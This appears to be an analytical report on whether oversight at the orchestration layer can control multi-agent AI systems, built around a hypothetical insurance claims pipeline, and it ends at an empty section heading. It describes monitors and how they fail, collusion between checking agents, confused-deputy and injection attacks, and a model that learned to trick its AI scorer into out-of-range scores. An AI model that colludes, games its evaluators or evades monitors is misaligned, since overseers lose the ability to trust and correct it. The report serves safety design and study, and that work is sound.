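# Whether oversight at the orchestration layer is enough to control multi-agent AI systems

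## What the orchestration layer is, and what it would take for oversight there to suffice

A multi-agent AI system has two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another's work. The orchestration layer is the software around those agents that determines which agent does what, what each may see and do, how agents pass on results, and how those results are checked. That makes it an obvious place to put safety controls, and some people who build or govern these systems think controls there are enough. Critics reply that groups of agents can behave in ways that no designer specified and that no orchestration layer would catch. The disagreement is hard to judge without knowing what the layer can do and what "enough" means.

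### Agents, and why developers split work among them

An agent is a language model running in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, break the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome, then starts again. Software called a harness turns the model's text into actions, such as a database query or an edit to a file, and turns the outcome back into text for the model. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent in this sense. Because the loop lets an agent drop a failed approach and try another, nobody can list in advance everything it will do.

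Developers split up jobs that one agent could in principle do alone, partly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and several agents with separate contexts can work through more material in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that breaks a research question into parts and hands them to subagents. On the company's internal test, this arrangement beat a single agent running the lead's model by 90.2%. It also used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many as a chat.

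Splitting the work can also save money when only the planner is expensive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, a strong model that planned and left execution to cheaper ones reached 96% of its solo performance on a web-search benchmark at 46% of the cost. Another reason to split the work, which bears directly on control, is that an agent with a narrow job needs few permissions.

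The use of connected agents varies by setting. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools. Customer-facing systems typically passed a case from a router to a specialist agent, often with only one agent active at a time. A few months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported a run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

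### A claims system

Insurance claims make a good example because the work divides into stages and ends in a consequential action, a payment. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. It has seven agents. A planner starts the workflow, other agents check the coverage, the weather and signs of fraud and calculate the payout, and a "cyber" agent monitors data security. An audit agent then summarises the decisions for a person, who makes the payment decision. Allianz is also developing agents with Anthropic for motor and health insurance, covering work from intake documents to claims processing.

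In a small hypothetical example, an insurer handles water-damage claims with an orchestrator, which assigns the work, and three worker agents, which carry it out. A customer uploads a form, some photographs and a repair invoice for €1,800.

| Step | What enters | Who may act, and how | What goes on to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | The customer's upload | The orchestrator may open a case and call the worker agents | The uploaded files |
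| Intake | The uploaded files | The intake agent may read these files and nothing else | A record: claim number, policy number, date of incident, amount claimed, list of documents |
| Assessment | The record and the documents it lists | The assessor may read the policy and the customer's past claims | A verdict (pay, refuse, or refer to a person), an amount, and the policy clause behind it |
| Payment | A verdict of "pay" and the amount | The payment agent may send up to €2,000 to the bank account named in the policy | A receipt |
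| Closing | The receipt | The orchestrator may send the customer a standard letter | The closed case, to the archive |

A handoff is when one agent passes a task or result to another. The intake agent's record follows an example from Reid and colleagues, who recommend fixed fields over free text because software can check that a form is complete. If the form is missing the date of the incident, the case stops, whereas a free-text record without the date may well go through, and the assessor may guess it.

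*Beyond Task Success* (2026) lists the controls a developer can attach to the orchestration layer, including routing, tool permissions, approval gates and rollback. In the claims system, these controls are routing code, permission controls and a trusted monitor.

Routing code fixes the order of events. It calls the payment agent only when the case contains a verdict of "pay", returns a record with an empty field, and sends a verdict of "refer" to a human claims handler. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that retrieve information, says such components control agents "structurally rather than cognitively", meaning that no model chooses which agent runs next.

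Permission controls limit which tools, data and accounts an agent can use. The intake agent has no access to the payment tool, so a forged invoice with a hidden instruction to pay at once cannot make it move money. The payment tool rejects any amount over €2,000 and any unfamiliar bank account, whatever reason the payment agent gives. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) tested this kind of check in a small prototype that showed every agent the descriptions of all the tools in the system but kept each agent's actual permissions narrow. Over 25 runs in each of three scenarios, the agents proposed 56, 45 and 86 actions outside their bounds, and the software refused every one. Nobody was attacking the system, and the paper presents the results as a demonstration of the mechanism rather than a security evaluation.

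A trusted monitor is a model or program, vetted separately from the agents, that reads their actions and flags or stops suspect ones. Here it compares the assessor's verdict with the documents and holds the payment if, for example, the verdict cites a burst pipe but the photographs show a leaking roof. No limit on tools or amounts would catch that mismatch. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes limiting what an agent is able to do, as the €2,000 ceiling does, from supervising what it does, as the monitor does. A monitor need not be as capable as the agents it watches, at least for some jobs. Anthropic notes that a small, fast model can inspect what tools return before the agent reads it.

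Luo and Leon-Garcia allow for four outcomes of a check: let the action through, block it, alter it (for instance, by deleting a customer's bank details from a message to the plumber), or pause it until a person has looked at it.

### When the orchestrator is itself a model

The claims system so far doesn't need an intelligent orchestrator. A page of code could open the case, call the three agents in order and send the letter. Such an orchestrator takes the same route whenever it receives the same results, and a programmer can learn every possible route by reading the code. But it works badly in cases the programmer did not foresee, such as a customer describing two separate leaks on one form.

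A language model in the same position could split that form into two cases, call a second assessor, or write to the customer for details. It could also make poor decisions. Early versions of the lead agent in Anthropic's research system created 50 subagents for simple queries, and its developers found that small changes to the lead agent could change the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. A model orchestrator is itself an agent, with an agent's weaknesses, and needs oversight like the others. Luo and Leon-Garcia describe a third type of orchestrator, between code and a language model, that uses a routing policy learned from data. They expect many systems to combine the types, with fixed logic for familiar cases and a model for unusual ones.

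The orchestrator is only one component of the orchestration layer. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, a model orchestrator can submit a request to add an agent or widen a permission, but the request takes effect only after a fixed rule-checker outside the orchestrator has compared it with the written specification. The orchestrator cannot edit that specification. Under this design, a model in the claims system could choose which agents look at a claim but could not raise the €2,000 ceiling. If the ceiling were instead a sentence in the orchestrator's prompt, the insurer would be relying on the model to follow it.

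How the system is organised also matters. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, sorts multi-agent systems into centralised, distributed and hybrid forms. The claims system is centralised because every handoff goes through the orchestrator. In a distributed version, the intake agent would pick an assessor and write to it directly, and any check on that message would have to be on the channel between them.

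### Treating the system as an instrument

An instrument here means a system whose behaviour follows from what its controller specifies and can change. An insurer that sees its claims system as an instrument treats it much as it treats its payroll software. The insurer sets every agent's objectives and permissions, takes responsibility for the results, and corrects faults by changing the specification. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) similarly describes the orchestration layer as the system's control plane, where a planning unit breaks the goal into tasks, a policy unit holds the rules, and other units run the work, record its state and check the output. The paper's running example, a lender's loan applications, is close to the claims system.

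But agents, unlike payroll software, don't do the same thing every time. When Luo and Leon-Garcia ran three scenarios 25 times each, two produced a different sequence of events on every run, and the third produced 22 different sequences. A controller who wants to use agents as an instrument therefore has to settle for limiting what can happen, without fixing the sequence of events within those limits.

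Luo and Leon-Garcia write this down formally. Call the complete record of one run a trace, $\tau$, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of all conceivable traces. A specification $S$ marks each trace as permitted or not, which picks out a permitted region:

$$\mathcal{E}_S = \{\tau \in \mathcal{T} : \text{Permitted}_S(\tau) = 1\}$$

Let $\mathcal{A}(c)$ stand for the traces that the agents might realistically propose in a context $c$, meaning the prompts, files and messages in front of them. The layer has to ensure that whatever actually happens lies in both:

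$$\tau_{\text{realised}} \in \mathcal{A}(c) \cap \mathcal{E}_S$$

In the claims system, the assessor may word its verdict differently every time, but the insurer wants no run to contain a €2,500 payment that no person approved. Luo and Leon-Garcia expect the boundary to hold, provided the software can evaluate the constraints reliably. Staying within the boundary doesn't guarantee good work, since an assessor that refused every valid claim would break none of the rules described so far.

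### Four conditions

Oversight at the orchestration layer is sufficient against a class of harms only if all four of these conditions hold: reach, specification, recognition and timeliness. If any one fails, the harm can get through, however well the others are met.

Reach means that every interaction that matters passes through a point the layer controls. Payments in the claims system meet this condition as long as the payment tool is the only way to move money. But if the intake agent and the assessor can both write to a shared folder of notes that no check covers, one agent's mistaken note about a policy can shape the other's verdicts without any handoff that the layer inspects. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes its own control system, raises this problem for orchestrators that only plan and sequence the work. Each agent still carries out its own tool calls, and nothing authorises a call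 when it runs. That is right about orchestrators of that kind, but it follows from how the paper models them, and the model doesn't include a payment tool with its own ceiling.

Developers can design a system so that its orchestration layer reaches the agents in it. In the run that Martin and colleagues describe, each of the 1,000 agents worked in a sealed environment with no internet access and could connect to the outside only through a gateway, which carried its calls to the model, the shared code and the shared database. Operators have less control over agents that customers bring. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human users gains an agent its operator does not govern as soon as a customer sends an AI agent to fill in the form. An insurer in this position controls the form but not the customer's agent.

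Specification means that the rules at those points capture the harm. Suppose a customer with an inflated loss of €9,000 files it as five claims of €1,800. The payment tool approves all five because each is under the ceiling. The rule worked as written, but it covered single payments and the harm was in the total. Luo and Leon-Garcia give a similar case in which an agent reads a database and then sends a message outside the company. Each action is harmless alone, but the sequence may be a leak. Rules can cover sequences. *Beyond Task Success* describes work that writes a policy as a function of which agent is acting, what has happened so far, what the agent proposes to do next, and the state of the organisation. With those inputs, the insurer could cap the total paid on one insurance policy for one event, but only if someone thinks to write that rule beforehand.

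Recognition means that the information available at the check is enough to tell a harmful pattern from a harmless one. Software cannot simply evaluate a rule like "Do not pay fraudulent claims". Two invoices with nearly identical wording may come from a forger, or from a town's only plumber billing for similar repairs after a storm. Luo and Leon-Garcia write that fixed checks suit permissions and budgets, while judgements about content need trained classifiers or language models, which can enforce rules only probabilistically.

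As a hypothetical example, if 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the honest claims, it holds 90 fraudulent claims and 297 honest ones. Fewer than one in four of the claims the handler reviews are fraudulent, and ten fraudulent claims still get paid.

Timeliness means that the layer, or a person it alerts, can stop the harm before it is done. If the money leaves at noon and an audit program reads the day's cases at midnight, the audit can't prevent that day's losses, even if it detects every fraud. Martin and colleagues used a classifier to examine each command and file edit before it ran, and a separate offline monitor to review the team's actions afterwards.

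Agents also have to stop when someone orders them to. If the insurer withdraws the payment agent's authority halfway through a batch, and the software checks authority only when a batch begins, the remaining payments still go out. For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged action. They also want a shutdown of the orchestrator to stop the agents under it. Requiring a person to approve each payment gives more time to intervene, but that person may not examine it closely. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number of requests grew.

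Whether oversight suffices depends on the harm. For payments above €2,000 that no person approved, all four conditions hold whatever the agents attempt, provided the payment tool's code is sound. Only that tool can move money, and it checks the amount against an exact limit before each transfer. For fraudulent claims under the limit, the same controls may meet the conditions of reach and timeliness, but recognition is partial at best. The insurer then has to decide what failure rate it can accept, which, as Reid and colleagues point out, depends on how bad each failure is.

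Or suppose the assessor tends to offer older customers slightly too little. Every offer passes through the layer, but no rule mentions age, and no single offer looks wrong. The pattern might show up when someone compares a few hundred cases, but by then the insurer will have paid those customers. A monthly audit could still be soon enough, since the insurer can pay them the difference.

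## The case that governing the orchestration layer is enough

The payment agent in the claims system can only write a request, and no money moves until ordinary software carries the request out. Whoever controls that software can refuse without knowing why the agent wrote the request. The case for governing agents through the orchestration layer rests on this fact. In its strongest form it goes as follows:

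1. An agent affects the world only by calling tools.
2. The orchestration layer grants every tool, and every call passes through it.
3. The layer can refuse any call, whatever reason the agent gives.
4. So whoever controls the layer limits what the whole system can do, whatever the agents "want".
5. The organisation can set the limits so that it could accept the worst outcome within them.
6. So governing the layer is enough.

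### How well the premises hold

Anthropic's engineers make a similar argument in their account of how they contain the company's model, Claude. They worry about careless or malicious users, models that do harm nobody asked for, and outside attackers. If a password never enters the sealed environment where an agent runs, the agent can't leak it in any of those cases. Training and prompts, by contrast, affect only what a model tends to do.

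An engineer can make steps 1 to 4 exact with a standard method for proving software safe. Let $I$ be the set of acceptable states of the system, $s_0$ the state in which it starts, and $P(s)$ the set of calls that the layer permits in state $s$. Write $s \cdot a$ for the state that follows call $a$. Suppose that

$$s_0 \in I, \qquad \text{and} \qquad s \cdot a \in I \ \text{ for every } s \in I \text{ and every } a \in P(s).$$

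Then the system stays in $I$ however many calls the agents make, and in whatever order. For the claims system, $I$ might contain every state in which no unapproved payment over €2,000 has gone out. The system starts in such a state, and the payment tool refuses any call that would take the system out of $I$. This holds even if the agents are all copies of one flawed model, or are all working for a forger. It also holds if they collude, meaning that they cooperate in a way that harms others or that the overseers did not want, because the proof covers every call that any of them could make.

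The proof assumes that only permitted calls change the state, which is less certain than it sounds because agents also influence the people who read what they write. If the assessor refers a claim to a human handler with a persuasive but wrong summary, the handler may approve a payment that the tool would otherwise have refused. A defender of the strategy can answer that delivering a summary is also a tool call. The layer can then decide who receives the summary and in what format, but it can't ensure that the summary is accurate.

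Step 2, the condition of reach, holds only if a developer builds it in. In the design that Adimulam and colleagues describe, every call to an outside tool goes through one standard interface, which checks the call's format, enforces access rights and keeps a record. Even then, a permitted tool may be able to do more than the developer intended. Anthropic learned from an outside security report that a list of permitted internet addresses gives an agent access to every function available at those addresses.

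Most of the disagreement is about step 5. An organisation could always satisfy it by granting no tools, but the system would then be safe and useless. The strategy needs a set of permissions wide enough for worthwhile work and narrow enough that the worst case is tolerable. Such a set plausibly exists for a system that handles small claims over spoiled food, with a person deciding each payment. It is much less plausible for a system that runs part of a power grid.

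The main official guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), reflects this. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five other cyber security agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, to which established security practice applies, but they also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

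Much of the published support for governing through the layer comes from vendors, who gain when customers believe that agents can be governed. Adimulam and colleagues, for example, all work for Skan AI, a software vendor. Anthropic sells agents too, though its engineering reports deserve more weight than marketing because they describe failures. Academic surveys recommend largely the same controls. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places a control at every step of an agent's loop: filters on its inputs, a check of its plan against constraints, permission checks when it acts, tests for anomalies afterwards, and a tamper-evident log throughout. These controls have broader support than step 6 does. Anthropic itself calls containment only one part of security.

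### What each control blocks

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. The six agencies illustrate what can happen without it, using a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to files across a company's devices. An insider who doesn't work in IT asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. If it could write only to the folders where patches go, it couldn't delete the logs, however the model interpreted the request.

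Permissions can be finer than that. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, can be allowed to only read a folder, to read and write in it, or to read and write but not delete. Developers can also keep data away from the agents. Reid and colleagues describe a design in which agents handle only placeholders, and a trusted program swaps in the real values after checking that the agents may output them. The payment agent could then send money to "the policyholder's account" without seeing the account number.

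A single agent with many permissions is dangerous even if each permission is reasonable on its own. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. Separation of duties blocks this because no agent can both start and approve a consequential action. The agencies suggest distinct roles for orchestrating, reading and acting, so an attacker who takes over the agent that reads suppliers' emails can't pay anyone directly.

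The attacker might still get the reading agent to ask the paying agent for a payment. If the paying agent complies, it becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this, because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. The software therefore has to check each request against what the person behind the task has authorised, and not accept a message from another agent as proof of permission. An agent that delegates should also pass on only as much of its authority as the job needs.

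Structured handoffs, such as the intake agent's record, keep one agent from guessing what another left out. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference the following week, and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot can look up the dates and the venue, but another agent makes the bookings. If the chatbot passes on the request in plain text, its message is accurate but omits where the contractor is flying from and in which class. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, as is usually the case, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

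In the second version, the chatbot has to fill in a form with fields for the departure airport and the cabin class. It doesn't have this information, so it leaves the fields blank. The booking agent stops and sends the chatbot back to the contractor, and buys the ticket only once the form is complete.

The form catches a missing answer but not a wrong one. If the chatbot had filled in the head-office airport itself, the contractor would have got the same useless ticket. Reid and colleagues also recommend checking the final result against the user's original request, but that wouldn't help here because the contractor never mentioned an airport. The company would need a rule that the airport can come only from the contractor or the personnel records.

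Failures of this kind are common. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. They also quote GitHub's engineers, who attribute such failures to "missing structure, not model capability". Forms would not prevent all of these failures, since the study's count includes cases in which an agent's actions didn't match its stated reasoning.

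Instructions from an orchestrator to its worker agents need structure too. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent at first sent short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The developers concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports similar findings from experiments with groups of agents. The agents worked together efficiently when they could treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggled as peers with no clear hierarchy. This supports governing the orchestration layer, because that layer can impose the arrangement in which agents work best.

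An approval gate holds an action until a person or a program approves it, so it suits actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting critical records. The six agencies want designers or operators, never the agents, to decide which actions need a person's approval. They suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by several agents and a person when they are high.

People's attention is limited, so approval gates work better when there are few of them. Tightening the hard limits on an agent can reduce the number needed. After Anthropic put its coding agent, Claude Code, in a sandbox that restricted its access to files and the network, the agent asked users for permission 84% less often.

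Another way is to sort actions by risk. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, which summarises an Anthropic post, the Claude Code team uses a classifier to grade the risk of every change to the product's code. Low-risk changes that pass the automatic checks need no human approval, medium-risk changes need one person's approval, and high-risk changes need two people's. From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to reverse fell by over 40%. The result is encouraging, but the gates were only one part of the new process, and the reversal rate reflects only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

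Budgets and stop conditions halt agents that fail to stop on their own. The six agencies describe a small flaw in an orchestrator that makes agents repeatedly replan and hand over vague subtasks until the traffic strains the system. A cap on the number of calls ends the loop whatever caused it. Qi and colleagues list tokens, time, money and energy as things to limit. Anthropic's research system has such guidelines, for example one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, or two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison. These guidelines are only in the prompt, but a software limit on the number of agents running at once would bind the lead agent. Reid and colleagues would also give agents a limited lifespan, so that a worker agent that loses its orchestrator eventually stops.

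A log helps people find out which of many handoffs went wrong, so they can change the rules before it happens again, but it blocks nothing by itself. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents were missing obvious information, the developers couldn't see why until they recorded full traces of the runs. Reid and colleagues would log what each agent inferred as well as what it received. In the travel example, the log would show that the booking agent had assumed an executive. Agents must not be able to tamper with this record, so the six agencies deny them write access to logs and hold any request to delete one until a person has reviewed it.

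Rollback limits the damage from errors that get past every other control. The layer saves the state of the work at intervals and returns to the last good version when something fails. This works for code and records, but not for a letter the customer has read or money a forger has withdrawn. A designer can therefore put gates in front of irreversible actions and leave reversible ones to rollback. Delaying an action may also keep it reversible for a while. If the claims system held each day's payments until the evening, the insurer could cancel any suspicious ones before they went out.

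A trusted monitor still has to judge content. Defenders of the strategy accept that the monitor will sometimes be wrong and count on the hard limits to keep the harm from each mistake small. This leaves open whether monitors and people can keep up with the agents.

### Accountability, and the comparison with firms

When several agents contribute to a wrong payment, it may be impossible to say which one caused it. The six agencies describe a case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents each make part of the decision with a limited view and leave fragmented logs. Reid and colleagues propose assigning responsibility beforehand, so that an identifiable party answers for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. Governing through the orchestration layer makes this reasonably fair, because whoever answers for the limits can also change them.

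This works only if one organisation has authority over all the agents and its records connect each agent to an owner. It fails if agents share a login. Accountability also works mostly after the fact. A named manager has a strong reason to fix the payment controls, but fixing them doesn't recover money already lost.

Firms have long had to get dependable work out of imperfect people. An employer can't read a bookkeeper's mind, so it limits what the bookkeeper can sign, has a colleague approve large invoices and keeps records for an auditor. Reid and colleagues think organisations can extend such practices to agents rather than invent new ones. In some respects agents should be easier to control than staff, because organisations can impose controls that few employees would put up with. An insurer can record everything its claims-assessing agent reads and writes, test it on a thousand invented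 claims before it handles a real one, and cut off its access halfway through a task.

The comparison fails where a firm's controls depend on human traits. Requiring two signatures works partly because a dishonest clerk has to find a colleague who is also willing to risk dismissal or prison, and neither threat deters an agent. If both signatures come from copies of one model, a forged invoice that fools one copy may well fool the other. Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw can appear in a whole population of agents at once, which doesn't happen in a workforce of independently minded people. Agents also act too fast for procedures that rely on staff having time to raise the alarm, and their messages to one another may become hard for people to read.

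Firms also rely on their employees to notice what the rules leave out. A claims handler who keeps seeing low offers to older customers might mention it to a manager. An agent with a narrow role is less likely to see the pattern. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study in which agents with narrow roles lost sight of the whole problem, and teams chose less ethical solutions than single agents did.

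Even with people, these controls fail fairly often. Employees steal and traders hide losses, and most firms survive because they can absorb the damage. The comparison with firms therefore mainly supports relying on the orchestration layer where an organisation can absorb the losses.

### What central control costs

Central control slows down parallel work. Suppose that a share $q$ of a job has to go through the orchestrator one item at a time, while $n$ agents divide the rest equally. Compared with one agent, the group can be faster by a factor of at most

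$$\frac{1}{q + (1-q)/n}$$

This is Amdahl's law. If $q$ is 0.1, a hundred agents finish the job about nine times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast.

The lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 research system waited for each set of subagents to finish before it went on. This made coordination simpler, but one slow search could hold up the whole system, and the lead agent couldn't redirect its subagents while it waited. Running subagents and tools in parallel had cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, so the developers had a lot to gain from parallel work. The controls that slow the work most are those that make agents wait for a person or a model orchestrator. Automatic checks need not cause such delays, because many of them can run at once. The 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem all worked behind a gateway.

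Splitting up the work so that each agent has few permissions also has drawbacks. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, reports that Anthropic now advises many customers to merge their subagents back into a single agent. Each handoff is a summary that loses some detail, and when every team tests only its own subagent, nobody measures the overall result. One customer found a single agent about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. But a single agent needs all the permissions its subagents had, so merging them for speed gives up some of the protection that separate roles provide.

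Strict limits also rule out much of what makes agents attractive. Reid and colleagues report that risk assessors often won't approve a system whose possible actions nobody can list, and that many systems therefore never get past the experimental stage. The usual remedy is to restrict the system until a conventional risk assessment fits it, which leaves it mostly narrow, procedural jobs.

Organisations therefore have a reason to loosen the limits over time. Anthropic's engineers wrote in 2026 that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By 2026 such access was routine, and it made the company's developers more productive. Each time an organisation loosens the limits, the worst case gets worse, so it can lose its good grounds for step 5 even if its agents behave as they did before.

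Central control also makes the layer a single point of failure. Anthropic's review of its products found that widely used isolation software had held, but flaws had appeared in the parts the company built itself. Orchestration layers typically include a lot of custom code. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the user's files. Any failure during the machine's startup made the product unusable. The isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring the agent.

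A central planner can be a weak point even when the software works. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a system in which one agent planned, one carried out the plan and one criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

The six agencies advise organisations to use overlapping controls so that no single failure exposes the whole system. In the claims system, the insurer's bank could enforce its own limit on each transfer, which would stop a €25,000 payment even if a bug had disabled the ceiling in the payment tool. But the bank's limit would be outside the orchestration layer, so an insurer that needs it is no longer relying on the layer alone.

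## The case that groups of agents escape what their designers specified

Developers mostly specify agents one at a time, writing each agent's prompt, granting its permissions and testing it alone. Critics of relying on the orchestration layer argue that a group's behaviour depends just as much on how its agents respond to one another, which nobody specifies. One agent reads another's message, changes its plan, and writes something that changes a third agent's plan. After a few hundred such exchanges, the group may be doing something that its developers didn't ask for in any prompt and wouldn't have found by testing each agent alone.

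Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of this view in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They argue that agents can together cause disasters even when each is capable and faithful to its owner and all have very similar goals. Hard limits still bind such a group, but the agents can do plenty of harm within them, and agents that belong to different owners may have no common layer where anyone could set such limits.

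### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal fail to work together. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 for copies without this training.

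An orchestrator with authority over both cars could solve this by telling them to pull right. Hammond and colleagues suggest a similar remedy in which one agent announces its plan and the others, who want the same thing, have no reason not to follow. They also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models improve. It is harder to notice that coordination is needed, because designers won't think to write a rule about which way to pull over unless they know that the drivers learned different ones.

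Conflict arises among agents whose goals differ but overlap. The term covers any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another, not just fighting. Suppose thousands of AI assistants each reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can choose later. The restaurants turn people away and then sit half-empty. Each assistant does what its user wants, and no orchestrator has authority over them all.

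Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition or independent checking. The best-known case is pricing software at German petrol stations, which raised margins by 28% where only two stations competed. But agents with a single owner can collude too. An insurer's audit agent, for example, might start helping the assessor close cases instead of checking them. Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for making AI safe rely on one system checking another, and so fail if the two cooperate.

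Conflict and collusion come from the agents' incentives, so better models won't necessarily reduce them. More capable agents may be better at both.

### Seven risk factors

The taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely. The last column below, which this report adds, shows whether an orchestrator could remove each condition in a system where one organisation runs every agent.

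| Risk factor | Example | Could an orchestrator remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't | A trading agent learned to distort a financial benchmark, which misled other traders | Largely, by passing on what each agent needs |
| Network effects: small changes to agents or their links alter the whole group | GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles. By the eighth rewrite, its score on factual questions about them had fallen from 96% to under 60% | Partly, by shortening chains and sending the original along |
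| Selection pressures: training and competition favour some behaviours over others | Over several generations of a game about sharing, GPT-4 agents became less cooperative while Claude agents stayed cooperative | Hardly, because most of the selection happens before the agents arrive |
| Destabilising dynamics: agents react to one another in a loop | In the 2010 "flash crash", US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading programs made the fall worse | Partly, by halting its own agents |
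| Commitment and trust: agents can't rely on promises, or bind themselves too rigidly | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were dead | Largely, by enforcing agreements in software and forbidding irrevocable ones |
| Emergent agency: the group has goals or abilities that its members lack | Hypothetical moderation bots, each built to filter posts or raise engagement, together shift users' politics | Unclear |
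| Multi-agent security: groups open up new kinds of attack | Two models that each produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time did so 43% of the time when an attacker combined them | Partly, but an attacker can run an orchestrator too |

Removing even the removable factors can create new risks. The payment agent in the claims system receives only a verdict and an amount, so it can't detect that the repair invoice is for a different house. Giving it the invoice would fix this, but would also expose it to any instruction a forger had hidden there. Least privilege creates information asymmetries on purpose, and a designer has to decide whether the asymmetry or the exposure is the bigger risk.

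Selection pressure is the factor the orchestrator can control least. An insurer can choose a model that tends to cooperate, but it can't retrain the model through routing code. The insurer may also add selection pressure of its own. If it tries several versions of the assessor each month and keeps whichever closes the most cases, it will end up with an assessor that is good at closing cases, whether or not it decides them well.

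### Supervisors with the same blind spots

Hard limits can't judge content, so a lot depends on monitors, many of which are language models. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that such supervisors share a "representational substrate" with the agents they watch. Roughly, this means that a supervisor that learned from the same text in the same way as a worker agent will tend to interpret situations as the worker does and miss the same things. The supervisor also reads the agents' messages, so an argument that misled them may mislead it too. Adding more supervisors doesn't help much if they come to agree with one another's judgements.

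Suppose again that a monitor catches 90 of 100 fraudulent claims. An equally good second monitor that made its mistakes independently would catch about nine of the remaining ten, while a second copy of the first monitor might catch none of them.

Bisconti and colleagues don't measure how often supervisors inherit blind spots, and their argument is weaker when the supervisor comes from a different developer. It doesn't apply to the €2,000 ceiling, which doesn't depend on judging the claim. An orchestration layer can also provide the remedies they propose: different kinds of oversight signal, more than one path for observing the agents, and separate authority for each supervisor. The argument is therefore a good reason not to build the layer out of copies of one model, but it doesn't refute the strategy.

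Agents can also attack the models that supervise them. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that described how to manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another model would score the reviews, it tried to trick the scorer in 4% of cases, and got scores of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried this when it expected a human scorer. Nobody had told it to cheat, but the training documents had shown it roughly how to do so.

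Bisconti and colleagues also propose a boundary, the "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon", beyond which a group becomes unstable even though every model in it remains aligned. In their account, dense connections between agents, reasoning that outsiders can't follow, and goals that drift apart each bring a group closer to the boundary. Once the group crosses it, correcting individual agents no longer helps. They suggest ways to measure how close a group is, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents. But they give no value at which a group crosses the boundary, and they describe the framework as conceptual and still in need of experiments.

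"Institutional AI" would move oversight inside the group. Agents would rate one another's compliance, lower the influence of those that broke the rules, and propose new rules when behaviour drifted. Separate agents would write, interpret and carry out the rules. This system could react faster than a person. It also seems vulnerable to the paper's own objection, because agents with a common blind spot would rate one another's mistakes as compliant.

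### Anderson's four lessons

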